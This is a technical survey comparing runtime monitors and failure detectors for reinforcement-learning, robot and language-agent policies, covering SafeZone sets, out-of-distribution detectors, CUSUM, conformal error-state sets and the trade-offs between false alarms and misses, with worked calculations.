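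Both methods limit the share of single states outside the region, whereas a SafeZone C limits the probability that a run τ leaves it at any point, requiring Pr[τ ⊆ C] ≥ 1 − ρ. A set of popular states may not contain even one complete run, as in the hospital robot example.

Keeping every state whose visit probability is above a threshold can also keep more states than necessary. For the same robot, the possible sets are the dock alone, the dock and the lobby, those two with the corridor and the pharmacy, or all ten states. All six wards have the same visit probability, so a threshold keeps either all of them or none. The smallest set that at most half of the runs leave has five states, but the threshold method has to use all ten.

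A threshold can still control how many whole runs raise an alert. A run stays inside the region exactly when its highest score is at most c. The engineer can therefore record the highest score of each of n fresh normal runs, sort these scores in ascending order, and set c to the score in position ⌈(1 − ρ)(n + 1)⌉. With 99 runs and ρ = 0.05, this is the 95th score, and the next normal run raises an alert with probability at most 5%.

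This is conformal calibration again. It works with any score, but a poor score may require a region so large that it also contains most faults.

### Faults that leave every state ordinary

Suppose a patrol robot repeatedly visits four stations in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and a fault reverses its direction. The robot still spends a quarter of its time at each station, so any score that depends only on the current station has the same distribution as before. No threshold can separate faulty runs from normal ones, because the score, like a SafeZone, does not depend on the order of states.

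*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of unusual runs. The agent may reach a state that it rarely visited in training, or the environment may respond differently in states that the agent often visited. Scores for single states suit the first cause, but detecting the second requires some model of what should happen next.

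The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, consists of several neural networks. Each learns from normal runs to predict a probability distribution over the next state, given the present state and action. At every step, the monitor draws K guesses from each of M networks and scores the closest one:

zₜ = minₘ,ₖ ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Using the closest guess avoids false alarms when several outcomes are normal. If a dropped peg is equally likely to roll left or right, some guesses should be close to each outcome. But the score also stays low during a fault if even one network predicts the fault's outcome.

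PEDM can also miss an unfamiliar state if the next step from it is predictable. Mittag and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gap in transition models generally. If a delivery robot takes a wrong turn into a corridor it has never visited, its wheels may still move it exactly as the model predicts.

Another score uses the disagreement between the networks:

zₜ = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄ₜ₊₁‖²

Here ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of network m and s̄ₜ₊₁ is the average prediction. The predictions tend to differ where the networks had little training data. The formula does not include sₜ₊₁, the state that actually follows, so the score can stay low when the patrol robot goes backwards if all the networks predict that it will go forwards.

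In an early comparison, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested three uncertainty methods on simulated tasks, changing the physical parameters of some tasks and corrupting the images in others. Of the three, ensembles detected the changes best.

### What a conformal guarantee can promise

The detector of Prashant and colleagues contains five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. An unusual transition should produce a large reconstruction error. The detector flags a new step if all five of its errors are at or above the δ-quantile of errors from normal steps. According to the paper, this guarantees the detection of a share 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions.

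The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The calibration data contain no OOD transitions, so any guarantee of catching them depends on assuming that their errors are at least as large as normal ones. Even if this is true, a low threshold catches most faults only because it flags most steps, and with δ = 0.05 a single network would flag about 95% of normal steps.

Requiring all five networks to agree lowers this to about 77% if their errors are independent, but it can lower the detection rate for faults in the same way. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

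The more common conformal method sets the threshold near the top of the normal errors, so that at most 5% of normal steps exceed it. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses. It also assumes that the calibration scores are interchangeable with new ones, which is doubtful for consecutive steps of the same run. Using one score per run, as described above, avoids that problem.

Researchers usually report how well a detector ranks runs as AUROC, the chance that an abnormal case scores higher than a normal one. This measure does not depend on the detector's threshold. Prashant and colleagues tested their detector on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 unchanged runs and 1,000 altered runs for each. They altered physical parameters such as gravity or disturbed the agent's actions. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.762 on a lunar lander, compared with 0.648 for PEDM. On a four-legged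 robot the two were nearly equal, at 0.814 and 0.799.

### Small deviations over many steps

Real faults often persist. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a camera lens, which distorts a whole series of images instead of a few random ones. They argue that earlier benchmarks neglected such faults, and they built tests in which the noise at each step depends on the noise before it:

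Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a fresh random disturbance. With φ = 0.95, the noise Yₜ grows to about 3.2 times the typical size of εₜ but changes by only about the size of εₜ per step. The noise therefore distorts the current and next states by nearly the same amount, so a monitor that predicts the next state from the current one may still have a small prediction error.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

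gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ē − a)

CUSUM keeps a running sum that starts at zero and cannot fall below it. Each step adds eₜ − ē − a, where eₜ is a quantity such as the prediction error, ē is its normal average, and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose ē = 1, a = 0.5, and the monitor raises an alert when the sum reaches 5. If the error rises to 2 and stays there, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and triggers an alert after ten steps. A single error of 4 raises the sum to only 2.5, and five normal steps bring it back to zero. CUSUM therefore suits lasting changes, but it can miss a brief shock and misses any lasting change smaller than the allowance.

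Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, a detector that scores a short window of recent observations. It treats each number in the state as a separate time series and calculates 794 statistics for each window, such as the number of peaks and how strongly successive values are related. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. The forest splits the data at random places and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The final score is the average over all the numbers in the state. A version called DEXTER+C feeds these scores into a CUSUM.

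Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the earlier values in the window:

s · exp(−Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)² / σ²)

The average responds to a lasting shift in the signal, and the similarity responds to a change in its shape. The constants s and σ set the scale. Training took about two seconds for DEEDEE, four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

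DEEDEE, the simpler detector, did about as well as DEXTER when noise distorted the observations, with six wins, one tie and five losses in 12 tests. (The paper's text gives seven wins, but its table shows six.) When the noise changed the state itself, DEEDEE won ten of 12 tests. Two statistics were enough for these faults, although the researchers needed an extra 100 runs to tune σ.

How DEEDEE compares with PEDM depends much more on the fault. In the 24 noise tests, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.87, and DEEDEE scored higher in 23 of them. But in four of five tests with severe changes to a simulated reaching arm, such as disturbed actions or an added force, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE.

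DEXTER and DEEDEE both score each number in the state separately, so they can miss contradictions between numbers. For example, a car's speedometer may read zero while its position changes steadily, though each reading is ordinary on its own.

### Eight detectors against nine faults

OOD-RL-Bench compares most of these scores on the same runs. Mittag and colleagues used one trained policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft whose state is eight numbers describing its position, velocity, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then tested the detectors on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each kind. The fault started a third of the way through each run.

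The researchers compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run that had the same random seed. This controls for drift, which many scores show during a run even without a fault. One detector measures how quickly a run diverges from similar ones. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same run, but only 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same step. Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after the start of the fault, so drift may have affected their figures.

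The table shows averages over the nine faults. The third column gives the share of normal steps that a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured using the detector's own threshold and cannot exceed 334 steps, the value recorded when the detector raised no alert.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
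| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent windows | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Divergence from similar runs | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, but it had the longest detection delay because its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal steps. Most faulty steps scored higher than their normal counterparts but stayed below that threshold.

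The best detector depended on the fault. Window statistics almost perfectly detected sensor noise, missing readings and readings shuffled in time. Kernel density was best when the observations suddenly shifted to a new range (AUROC 0.997). It was also best when an engine command got stuck (0.919), because the lander soon drifted into unfamiliar states. PEDM was best at detecting changes in how the lander moved. Its AUROC was 0.927 when each movement was 2.2 times as large as normal, but only 0.608 when it was 1.15 times as large.

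Two faults remained difficult for every detector. One was observation delay, which replaced each state with one from up to ten steps earlier. The delayed states were all ordinary, so scoring states one at a time could not reveal the fault. PEDM did best, at 0.697, presumably because an old state no longer fits the current action.

The other difficult fault exaggerated the lander's movements only when the main engine fired. PEDM was again the best, with an AUROC of only 0.636. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it would have had to flag about 88% of the normal ones. At its own threshold, it didn't raise an alert in any of the 20 runs.

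PEDM ranked runs with gradual drift better than CUSUM did, even though CUSUM's design should suit them. The comparison used only one choice of quantity for CUSUM to accumulate, one policy and one simulated task.

In their later work on transitions, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task and four kinds of fault. Their new detector combines two networks, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards from the next state to the present one. It achieved the highest AUROC, 0.958, but the backward network brought no measurable improvement in AUROC. The researchers therefore recommend a version that keeps only the forward prediction. Its basic score is

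−log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where q is the probability density that the network assigns to the observed next state. The monitor calculates how many standard deviations this score is from its normal average at the same time step, ignoring the sign, and then averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Averaging over a longer window improved detection more than including the action did. At a medium fault severity, a window of 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC of the two-network detector by 0.040, while including the action raised it by only 0.010 across all severities. A frozen policy usually chooses similar actions in similar states, so the state already contains most of the information about the action. Even the version without actions compared each state with the one before it, so these results don't show that single states are enough.

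## Monitors that learn from past failures

An out-of-distribution detector can flag both a repaired gripper and a broken one, because both change how the arm behaves, but the operator only wants to hear about the broken one. A monitor trained on past runs labeled by how they ended can learn which states tend to come before a jammed or dropped peg, and ignore harmless changes. It can also learn to detect harm that the policy causes routinely, such as the badly adjusted arm's jams, which a SafeZone would treat as normal.

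Labels can also replace rules that nobody knows how to write. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a surgical robot that has to handle soft tissue gently and a drone flying near people, who differ in how much speed they will tolerate. In both cases a person can watch a run and stop it when it looks unsafe, without having to define "unsafe".

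### Learning from the agent's value estimates

SMARLA, the 2023 monitor of Zolfagharian and colleagues, is an early method of this kind. It works with agents trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. The engineer builds the monitor as follows:

1. Run the finished policy from many starting states, and label each run "unsafe" if it breaks a safety requirement.
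2. Group states with similar Q-values. States s₁ and s₂ belong together if ⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for every action a, where d sets the width of the groups.
3. Describe each run by a list of zeros and ones that shows which groups it visited.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the label from the list.

During a new run, the monitor updates the list at every step and raises an alert when the predicted probability of a violation is high enough.

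With d = 1 and two actions, the Q-values (7.3, 4.1) and (7.9, 4.6) both round up to (8, 5), so the two states share a group. In a simulated driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. However, the groups depend on the reward. If an assembly arm's reward ignores the force on the casing, a gentle push and a dangerous one may have the same Q-values, and the monitor would group them together.

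Zolfagharian and colleagues raise the alert when the upper end of the interval p ± 1.96σ/√m reaches 50%, where p is the average prediction of the m trees and σ measures how much they differ. Adding trees narrows this interval even without new data, so although they treat it as a range for the true probability, it is safer to think of the rule as a threshold on p slightly below 50%. With 100 trees and σ = 0.4, the alert comes when p reaches about 42%.

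SMARLA was tested on 1,000 new runs of each of three simulated tasks. A violation meant that a cart balancing a pole went too far from the centre, a car climbing a hill crossed the left border, or a car on a highway hit another vehicle.

| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Average steps left after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Hill climb | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
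| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

If the pole falls but the cart stays near the centre, the run counts as safe, so an alert would be a false alarm. This definition suits an operator who cares more about preventing damage than about completing the task.

The highway results are much weaker. About half of the alerts were false, and at least one came a single step before the collision. The monitor's accuracy levelled off at around step 12, but the runs it flagged correctly lasted only about seven steps on average. Counting visits to each group, instead of recording only whether the run visited it, eventually gave more accurate predictions but raised false alarms to 67.

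A new run sometimes reaches a group that never appeared in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the run then, but chose to ignore the new group because the monitor could still classify these runs correctly from the other groups. A SafeZone monitor built on the same groups would raise an alert when the run reached the new group.

### A set of error states

SMARLA has no guaranteed limit on misses. Feldman and colleagues provide one by comparing new states with those in which earlier runs went wrong. A person watches the policy, usually in simulation, and stops each run when it first looks unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state. For each of the N error states x₁, …, x_N, the engineer finds the distance to the nearest other one:

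αᵢ = min over j ≠ i of d(xⱼ, xᵢ)

The operator chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of missed failures. The engineer sorts the distances in ascending order and sets the radius r to the k-th distance, where k = ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉. The monitor raises an alert whenever the current state is within r of any error state.

Suppose a supervisor stopped nine runs of the peg arm, at tilts of 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 21, 25 and 32 degrees. The distances from each tilt to its nearest neighbor, in sorted order, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7. With ε = 0.2, k is 8 and r is 4 degrees, so the monitor flags every tilt from 7 to 36 degrees. With ε = 0.1, r is 7 degrees and the monitor flags every tilt from 4 to 39 degrees. A tilt of 45 degrees is worse but raises no alert in either case, because the method uses only the distance from past errors. A peg that tilts gradually would pass through the flagged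 range first, but one that slips suddenly might not.

The proof of the limit on misses has three steps:

1. Suppose the next failing run ends in the error state x_{N+1}, and all N + 1 error states are independent draws from the same distribution. If we find the nearest-neighbour distance of each one, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank. It is therefore no larger than the k-th smallest of the others with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.
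2. The engineer calculates r before the new state exists, so it cannot serve as a neighbour of the old ones. Leaving it out can only make the old distances larger, so r is at least as large as the argument needs.
3. The final state of the failing run is therefore within r of an old error state with probability at least 1 − ε. A run that raises no alert at all raises none in its final state, so

Pr[no alert | the run becomes unsafe] ≤ ε

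This requires ε to be at least 1/(N + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 error states. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of recorded errors, and a monitor built from an unlucky set can miss more. An alert in the last state counts as a success, even though the person would have stopped the run then anyway. To get an earlier warning, the person has to stop runs early or mark a state from several steps before the failure.

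A SafeZone limits false alarms to a share ρ of normal runs but promises nothing about misses. An error-state set limits misses to a share ε of unsafe runs but promises nothing about false alarms, and a monitor that always raised an alert would satisfy its guarantee. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also recorded safe states y₁, y₂, … and used the score

s(x) = minᵢ d(xᵢ, x) − minⱼ d(yⱼ, x)

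The score is low when x is closer to a known error than to a known safe state. The threshold is calibrated as before, so the limit on misses still holds.

The test used a simulated quadcopter whose controller did not know about four obstacles and hit one in 52% of flights. Each monitor used 25 error states. For the same limit on misses, the combined score gave fewer false alarms than distance from error states alone. Distance from safe states alone did poorly because new flights could start far from the recorded ones. This supports the main argument for using failures, at least when starting points vary this much. A random forest, adjusted for the unequal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, did about as well as the combined score.

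In a second test, a camera-based policy had to fly through a gate. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The researchers compressed the images in four ways, and the average miss rate stayed below ε with each.

Acting on the alerts can undermine the guarantee by changing where errors occur. When the researchers forced the first quadcopter's controller to avoid the flagged region at all times, the quadcopter still collided in 32% of 50 flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles. It collided in 14% when it flew normally until its planned path entered the region and then steered towards a recorded safe flight.

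### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor for one such model, π0.5, without using any failures. They labelled step t of a successful run of length T with 1 − t/T, the share of the run still to come. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict this share. The alert score is

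s(t) = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 100 steps and the probe still gives 0.7 at step 60, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which means that the robot is well behind schedule.

On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.909. SAFE-MLP, a monitor that had also trained on 300 failed runs, reached 0.930. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the probe caught 64% of failures by the end of the run and SAFE-MLP caught 77%. SAFE-LSTM, a related monitor that trained on the same failures and takes earlier steps into account, also caught more than the probe by the end. The two monitors trained on failures differed in how early they caught them. Halfway through the run, SAFE-LSTM had caught 37% of failures, the probe 19% and SAFE-MLP 8%. On average, SAFE-LSTM detected a failure after 53% of the run, compared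 with 60% for the probe and 75% for SAFE-MLP.

Elapsed time may explain part of the probe's result. A stuck robot's score keeps rising, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used the highest score from each whole run, whereas Jadhav and colleagues compared runs only up to a common length.

On a real robot arm with six tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, which scores how unusual the activations are. But the simple averages of their figures for the six tasks are 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which puts FAIL-Detect ahead. The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling them, with an AUROC of 0.26, far below chance. A spill doesn't necessarily slow the arm down, so progress is a poor measure of this kind of harm. A monitor trained on failures could in principle learn to recognise a spill, but SAFE-MLP,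 one such monitor, reached only 0.38 on this task.

Jadhav and colleagues use failures that occur after deployment. Their monitor, Streaming Failure Forecasting, keeps most of its network fixed and refits only the last layer after each run. This layer is a list of weights θ that turns the features z into a risk score θ · z. After run e, the monitor chooses θ to minimise

Σₖ ρ^(e−k) · average of (yₖ − θ · z)² over run k + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

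plus a small stabilising term. Here yₖ is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and ρ is a discount (unrelated to the SafeZone limit) that gives older runs less weight. The term with a keeps θ close to the original weights θ₀ while there are few outcomes to learn from.

The alert threshold changes only after successful runs. It rises by 0.045 if the run triggered a false alarm and falls by 0.005 if it didn't. These changes balance when one in ten successful runs triggers an alert, which is the target rate.

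On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, the learning monitor averaged a ranking score of 0.656 after a switch of task or policy version, while the frozen monitor averaged 0.536. The learning monitor had no advantage in the first ten runs after the switch, but by runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 and the frozen one scored 0.51. Before any switch, the learning monitor scored lower than the frozen one, at 0.56 compared with 0.62.

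The gains in simulation were smaller, at 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test suites and zero on the fifth. On one suite, a score based on distance from successful runs did better than the learning monitor (0.805 against 0.748) without using any failures. The false alarm rate stayed near the 10% target except when lighting and objects changed together, when it rose to between 19% and 37%.

When such a monitor is used to stop runs, it also loses the labels most useful for training it, because nobody finds out whether a stopped run would have failed. Jadhav and colleagues examined this problem only by replaying recorded runs.

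### Automata from the logs of language agents

A language agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search and edit files. Its log already consists of separate steps, so there is no need to divide up continuous numbers. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn many such logs into one automaton:

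1. Replace each message with a label for its activity, such as "search" or "edit".
2. Merge all points that follow the same activity into one state. With n activities, this gives n + 1 states, including the start.
3. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting automata had between 7 and 43 states on twelve datasets, and on average they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new logs. A small set of states therefore describes these agents well. But the share of steps that an automaton could follow predicted failure no better than chance, because failing agents also take familiar steps.

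Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled runs to predict failures. Its inputs include how often a run visits each state, how many errors occur there, and how improbable each step is, measured as −log₂ P(activity | state). The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.941 on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company and 0.799 on SWE-agent, a dataset of agents that repair software. Both scores are for completed runs, when it is too late to intervene.

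Their runtime monitor uses two simple rules, based on how much a run repeats itself and how many different states it visits. On SWE-agent, it fired after 32% of the run on average, caught 95.5% of failures and was right in 85.9% of its alerts. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so alerts on every run would have been right almost as often. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 805 of the 843 failures, but it would also flag about 132 of the 157 successful runs, or 84%.

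The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914. On airline customer-service tasks the monitor scored 0.776, but an F1 score alone isn't enough to determine how many successful runs it flagged.

### Which policies came from reinforcement learning

Only the agents in the SMARLA tests are clearly products of reinforcement learning.

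| Study | Policy | Origin of the policy | Failures needed to build the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Three simulated agents | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Feldman and colleagues | Two quadcopter controllers | One plans with a model, the other imitates a planner | Yes |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | π0.5 | Fine-tuning on recorded runs | No |
| Jadhav and colleagues | Four vision-language-action models | Fine-tuning, with no mention of reinforcement learning | Yes |
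| Cho and colleagues | Language agents | Not described | Yes, for the failure classifier |

The proof for error-state sets does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it also applies to reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures from the last four studies are less certain to apply.

### Rare failures and new ones

A good policy seldom fails, so a monitor has few failures to learn from, and the next one may look different from those. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, an engineer needs about 99,000 runs to collect the 99 error states required to limit misses to 1%.

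A looser limit may be enough when failures are rare. If a share β of runs become unsafe, at most a share εβ become unsafe without an alert. With β = 0.001 and ε = 0.2, this is at most two runs in 10,000, and the guarantee requires only four error states. But the radius is then the largest of only four distances, so the monitor may also flag much of the normal behaviour.

None of the five studies tested a policy that rarely fails. Between 6% and 13% of SMARLA's training runs were unsafe, and the quadcopter and software agents failed far more often. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest collecting extra failures from late in the agent's training, but those failures come from earlier versions of the policy and may differ from the finished policy's failures.

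Feldman and colleagues tested new kinds of failure by changing where the quadcopter started, and so which obstacles it tended to hit. When the 25 error states included both kinds of collision, the miss rate stayed near the 5% target, even if one kind became much more common. When one kind was absent from the data, misses increased as it became more frequent. Their theory gives the limit

miss rate ≤ ε + (N/(N + 1)) · (2D − D²)

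where D measures how much the distribution of error states has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If half of future failures are of a kind missing from the data, D can be as high as 0.5 and the limit rises from 5% to about 77%.

Unfamiliar tasks can also be a problem for monitors trained without failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on three of their six simulated tasks and tested them on the other three. SAFE-MLP, which learns from failures, had an AUROC of 0.896, down from 0.930 when trained on all six. The AUROC of FAIL-Detect, which uses no failures, fell from 0.904 to 0.634, presumably because even successful runs of a new task look unusual. On the real arm, however, FAIL-Detect did better on new tasks, scoring 0.69 to SAFE-MLP's 0.60, so training on failures was no reliable advantage there.

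## Set size against the number of alerts

A SafeZone monitor is useful only if the set is small enough to inspect and normal runs rarely leave it. The guarantee for Finding SafeZone helps only if such a set exists, so the dispute is about how small a set can be for real policies if normal runs are to rarely leave it.

### A test on a grid

Cohen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. At each step it tries to move one square. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent drifts down. An agent that reaches the goal stays there, and every run ends after 300 steps.

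The main policy moves right until it reaches the last column and then goes up to the goal. A set of 250 of the 900 states, chosen using 2,000 runs, covered more than 80% of 2,000 other runs used for testing. With that set, up to a fifth of normal runs would raise an alert, or as many as 200 in a shift of 1,000 runs.

Finding SafeZone did better than both the visited set and the greedy method, which picks the most likely states at each time step. With 60 states, the greedy set was disconnected and contained no complete run, while Finding SafeZone's set contained several.

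Another policy corrects every drift by returning to the middle row before it moves right again. For this policy, all three methods covered more than 85% of runs with 14% of the states (about 126).

To cross the grid, an agent needs 29 successful moves to the right, and it drifts about 3.2 times on the way. An agent that corrects each drift at once is rarely more than a row or two below the middle, but if it waits until the last column to correct them, the drifts add up and its runs spread over many rows.

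If a drift replaces the intended move, we can calculate the exact alert rate for a set that contains the middle row and the d rows below it. Under the policy that corrects at once, a drift from the middle row takes the agent out of the set before it gets back with probability

p = 8 / (9^(d+1) − 1)

This is a standard result for a random walk that goes up nine times as often as down. The agent has to complete its 29 moves to the right without such an escape, so the coverage is

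(0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1p))²⁹

For d = 1, p is 0.1 and the coverage is about 73%. A similar calculation works for the policy that corrects at the end.

| Rows in the set | States | Alert rate, correcting at the end | Alert rate, correcting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 83% | 27% |
| 4 | 120 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 180 | 13% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.4% | Practically 0 |

For an alert rate of 0.4%, one policy needs 300 states and the other needs 120. The policy with the smaller set is almost as fast, since both take about 36 steps on average. Cohen and colleagues note that correcting at the end is faster, because an agent in the lowest row can move right without drifting further down. But under the stated rules, fewer than one run in 10,000 would reach the lowest row of this grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest searching for policies with small SafeZones as future work, and this example makes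 that look promising.

The calculated rates are much better than the published ones. A set of eight full rows, or 240 states, would have an alert rate below 3% even for the policy that corrects at the end. Perhaps the algorithms chose poor sets, or perhaps the simulated drift was stronger than the paper states, as the remark about the lowest row suggests.

So a small set with few alerts is possible, at least on an easy task with a policy that corrects its own deviations. Nobody seems to have published a test of Finding SafeZone outside grid worlds, so it is unclear how many real policies have such a set.

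### What a larger set hides

A larger set takes longer to inspect and can make faults harder to detect. Suppose the agent's motor weakens and the chance of a drift doubles to 20%. Under the policy that corrects at once, the alert rate rises from 27% to 76% with the 60-state set and from 0.4% to 8% with the 120-state set. With 300 states, only about two runs in 100,000 would raise an alert, so the operator would probably never learn of the fault.

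Cho and colleagues found a similar trade-off with agents that repair software. Their two-rule monitor caught nearly all failures but flagged most successful runs. With the repetition rule alone, and a threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms in their test, it caught only 11.3% of failures. They suggest this setting for automatic interventions, such as resetting the agent, where a false alarm is harmful.

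### Keeping every state that appears

An engineer who cares more about false alarms than about size can use the visited set. Evidence on how often new runs leave this set is mixed. Samaddar and colleagues found that new runs rarely went outside a record of 10,000 runs, but Gollapudi and colleagues found that about half of new taxi trips went outside a record of 100 trips.

A short argument gives an upper limit on the expected alert rate after n runs:

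1. Take n + 1 runs and treat the last one as new. It leaves the visited set of the others only if it visits a state that none of them visited.
2. Each state can be unique to at most one run, so at most |S| of the n + 1 runs have a unique state.
3. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. It therefore has a unique state with probability at most |S|/(n + 1).

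With Fₙ for the visited set after n runs, this gives

E[Δ(Fₙ)] ≤ |S| / (n + 1)

For 900 states and an alert rate of 1%, this requires about 90,000 runs. If the policy can reach only 120 of the states, the others don't count and 12,000 runs are enough.

If the runs are independent, the limit can be tighter. The probability that the new run visits state s and none of the n earlier runs did is p(s)(1 − p(s))ⁿ. This is largest when p(s) = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(2.72(n + 1)). Summing this maximum over 900 states reduces the requirement to about 33,000 runs. The requirement can't fall much further in general, because a policy may have hundreds of states that it visits about once each in 33,000 runs.

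Both limits assume the worst case. The engineer can get a better estimate from the record by counting the runs that contain a state found in no other run. If 12 of 2,000 runs do, the estimated alert rate is 0.6%. By the same exchangeability argument, this estimate is correct on average for a set built from 1,999 runs.

*SPoRt* (2025), a paper on policies with certified safety limits, contains a theorem that provides another check, using fresh runs. If none of N fresh runs escapes the set, then the escape probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the check takes 299 runs, far fewer than the 18,000 needed to estimate the escape probability to within one percentage point. But a good set can easily fail, since one with a true escape probability of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time.

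### Alerts per step and alerts per run

A detector that flags 1% of normal steps may sound precise. But if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alert in a run of 300 steps is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

To raise alerts on only 1% of runs, the detector could flag only about one step in 30,000.

Steps in a real run are usually dependent, and unusual steps tend to come together. If 1% of steps are flagged, a 300-step run has three flagged steps on average. If the runs that raise an alert contain m flagged steps on average, the share of runs with an alert is exactly 3/m. This share is 100% if every run has exactly three flagged steps, 10% if flagged steps come in bursts of 30 with at most one burst per run, and 1% if every step in each flagged run is flagged. A per-step rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any per-run rate from 1% to 100%.

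Some recent robot monitors avoid the problem by basing their thresholds on the false-alarm rate per run. Bhardwaj and colleagues define this rate as the share of successful runs in which the score ever passes the threshold. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of whether robot monitors' alarms are worth acting on, aims to flag 5% of successful runs in one dataset and then measures the actual rate on another. A SafeZone's ρ is also a per-run rate, but it applies only to runs of the chosen length.

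*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when its score stays above the threshold for several consecutive frames. If steps are independent, requiring three flagged steps in a row would reduce the 95% above to about 0.03%. The rule does little against bursts, which usually last longer than three steps. A SafeZone monitor could likewise wait for three consecutive states outside the set. This could only lower its alert rate, but the monitor would then miss a single hard push.

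False alarms also add up across runs. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 runs produce 50 on average. Cao and colleagues restart their barrier-certificate monitor for every run, so their limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5%, they could divide the 5% equally among the runs. The evidence needed for an alarm would then rise from 20 to 20,000, and many faults would end the run before the evidence reached that level.

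### When harm is rare

Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful. A monitor catches nine of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also raises about 1,000 alerts on the 99,990 harmless runs, so the chance that an alert is real is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Catching the tenth harmful run would raise this only to 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful runs caught | Alerts that are real |
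|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

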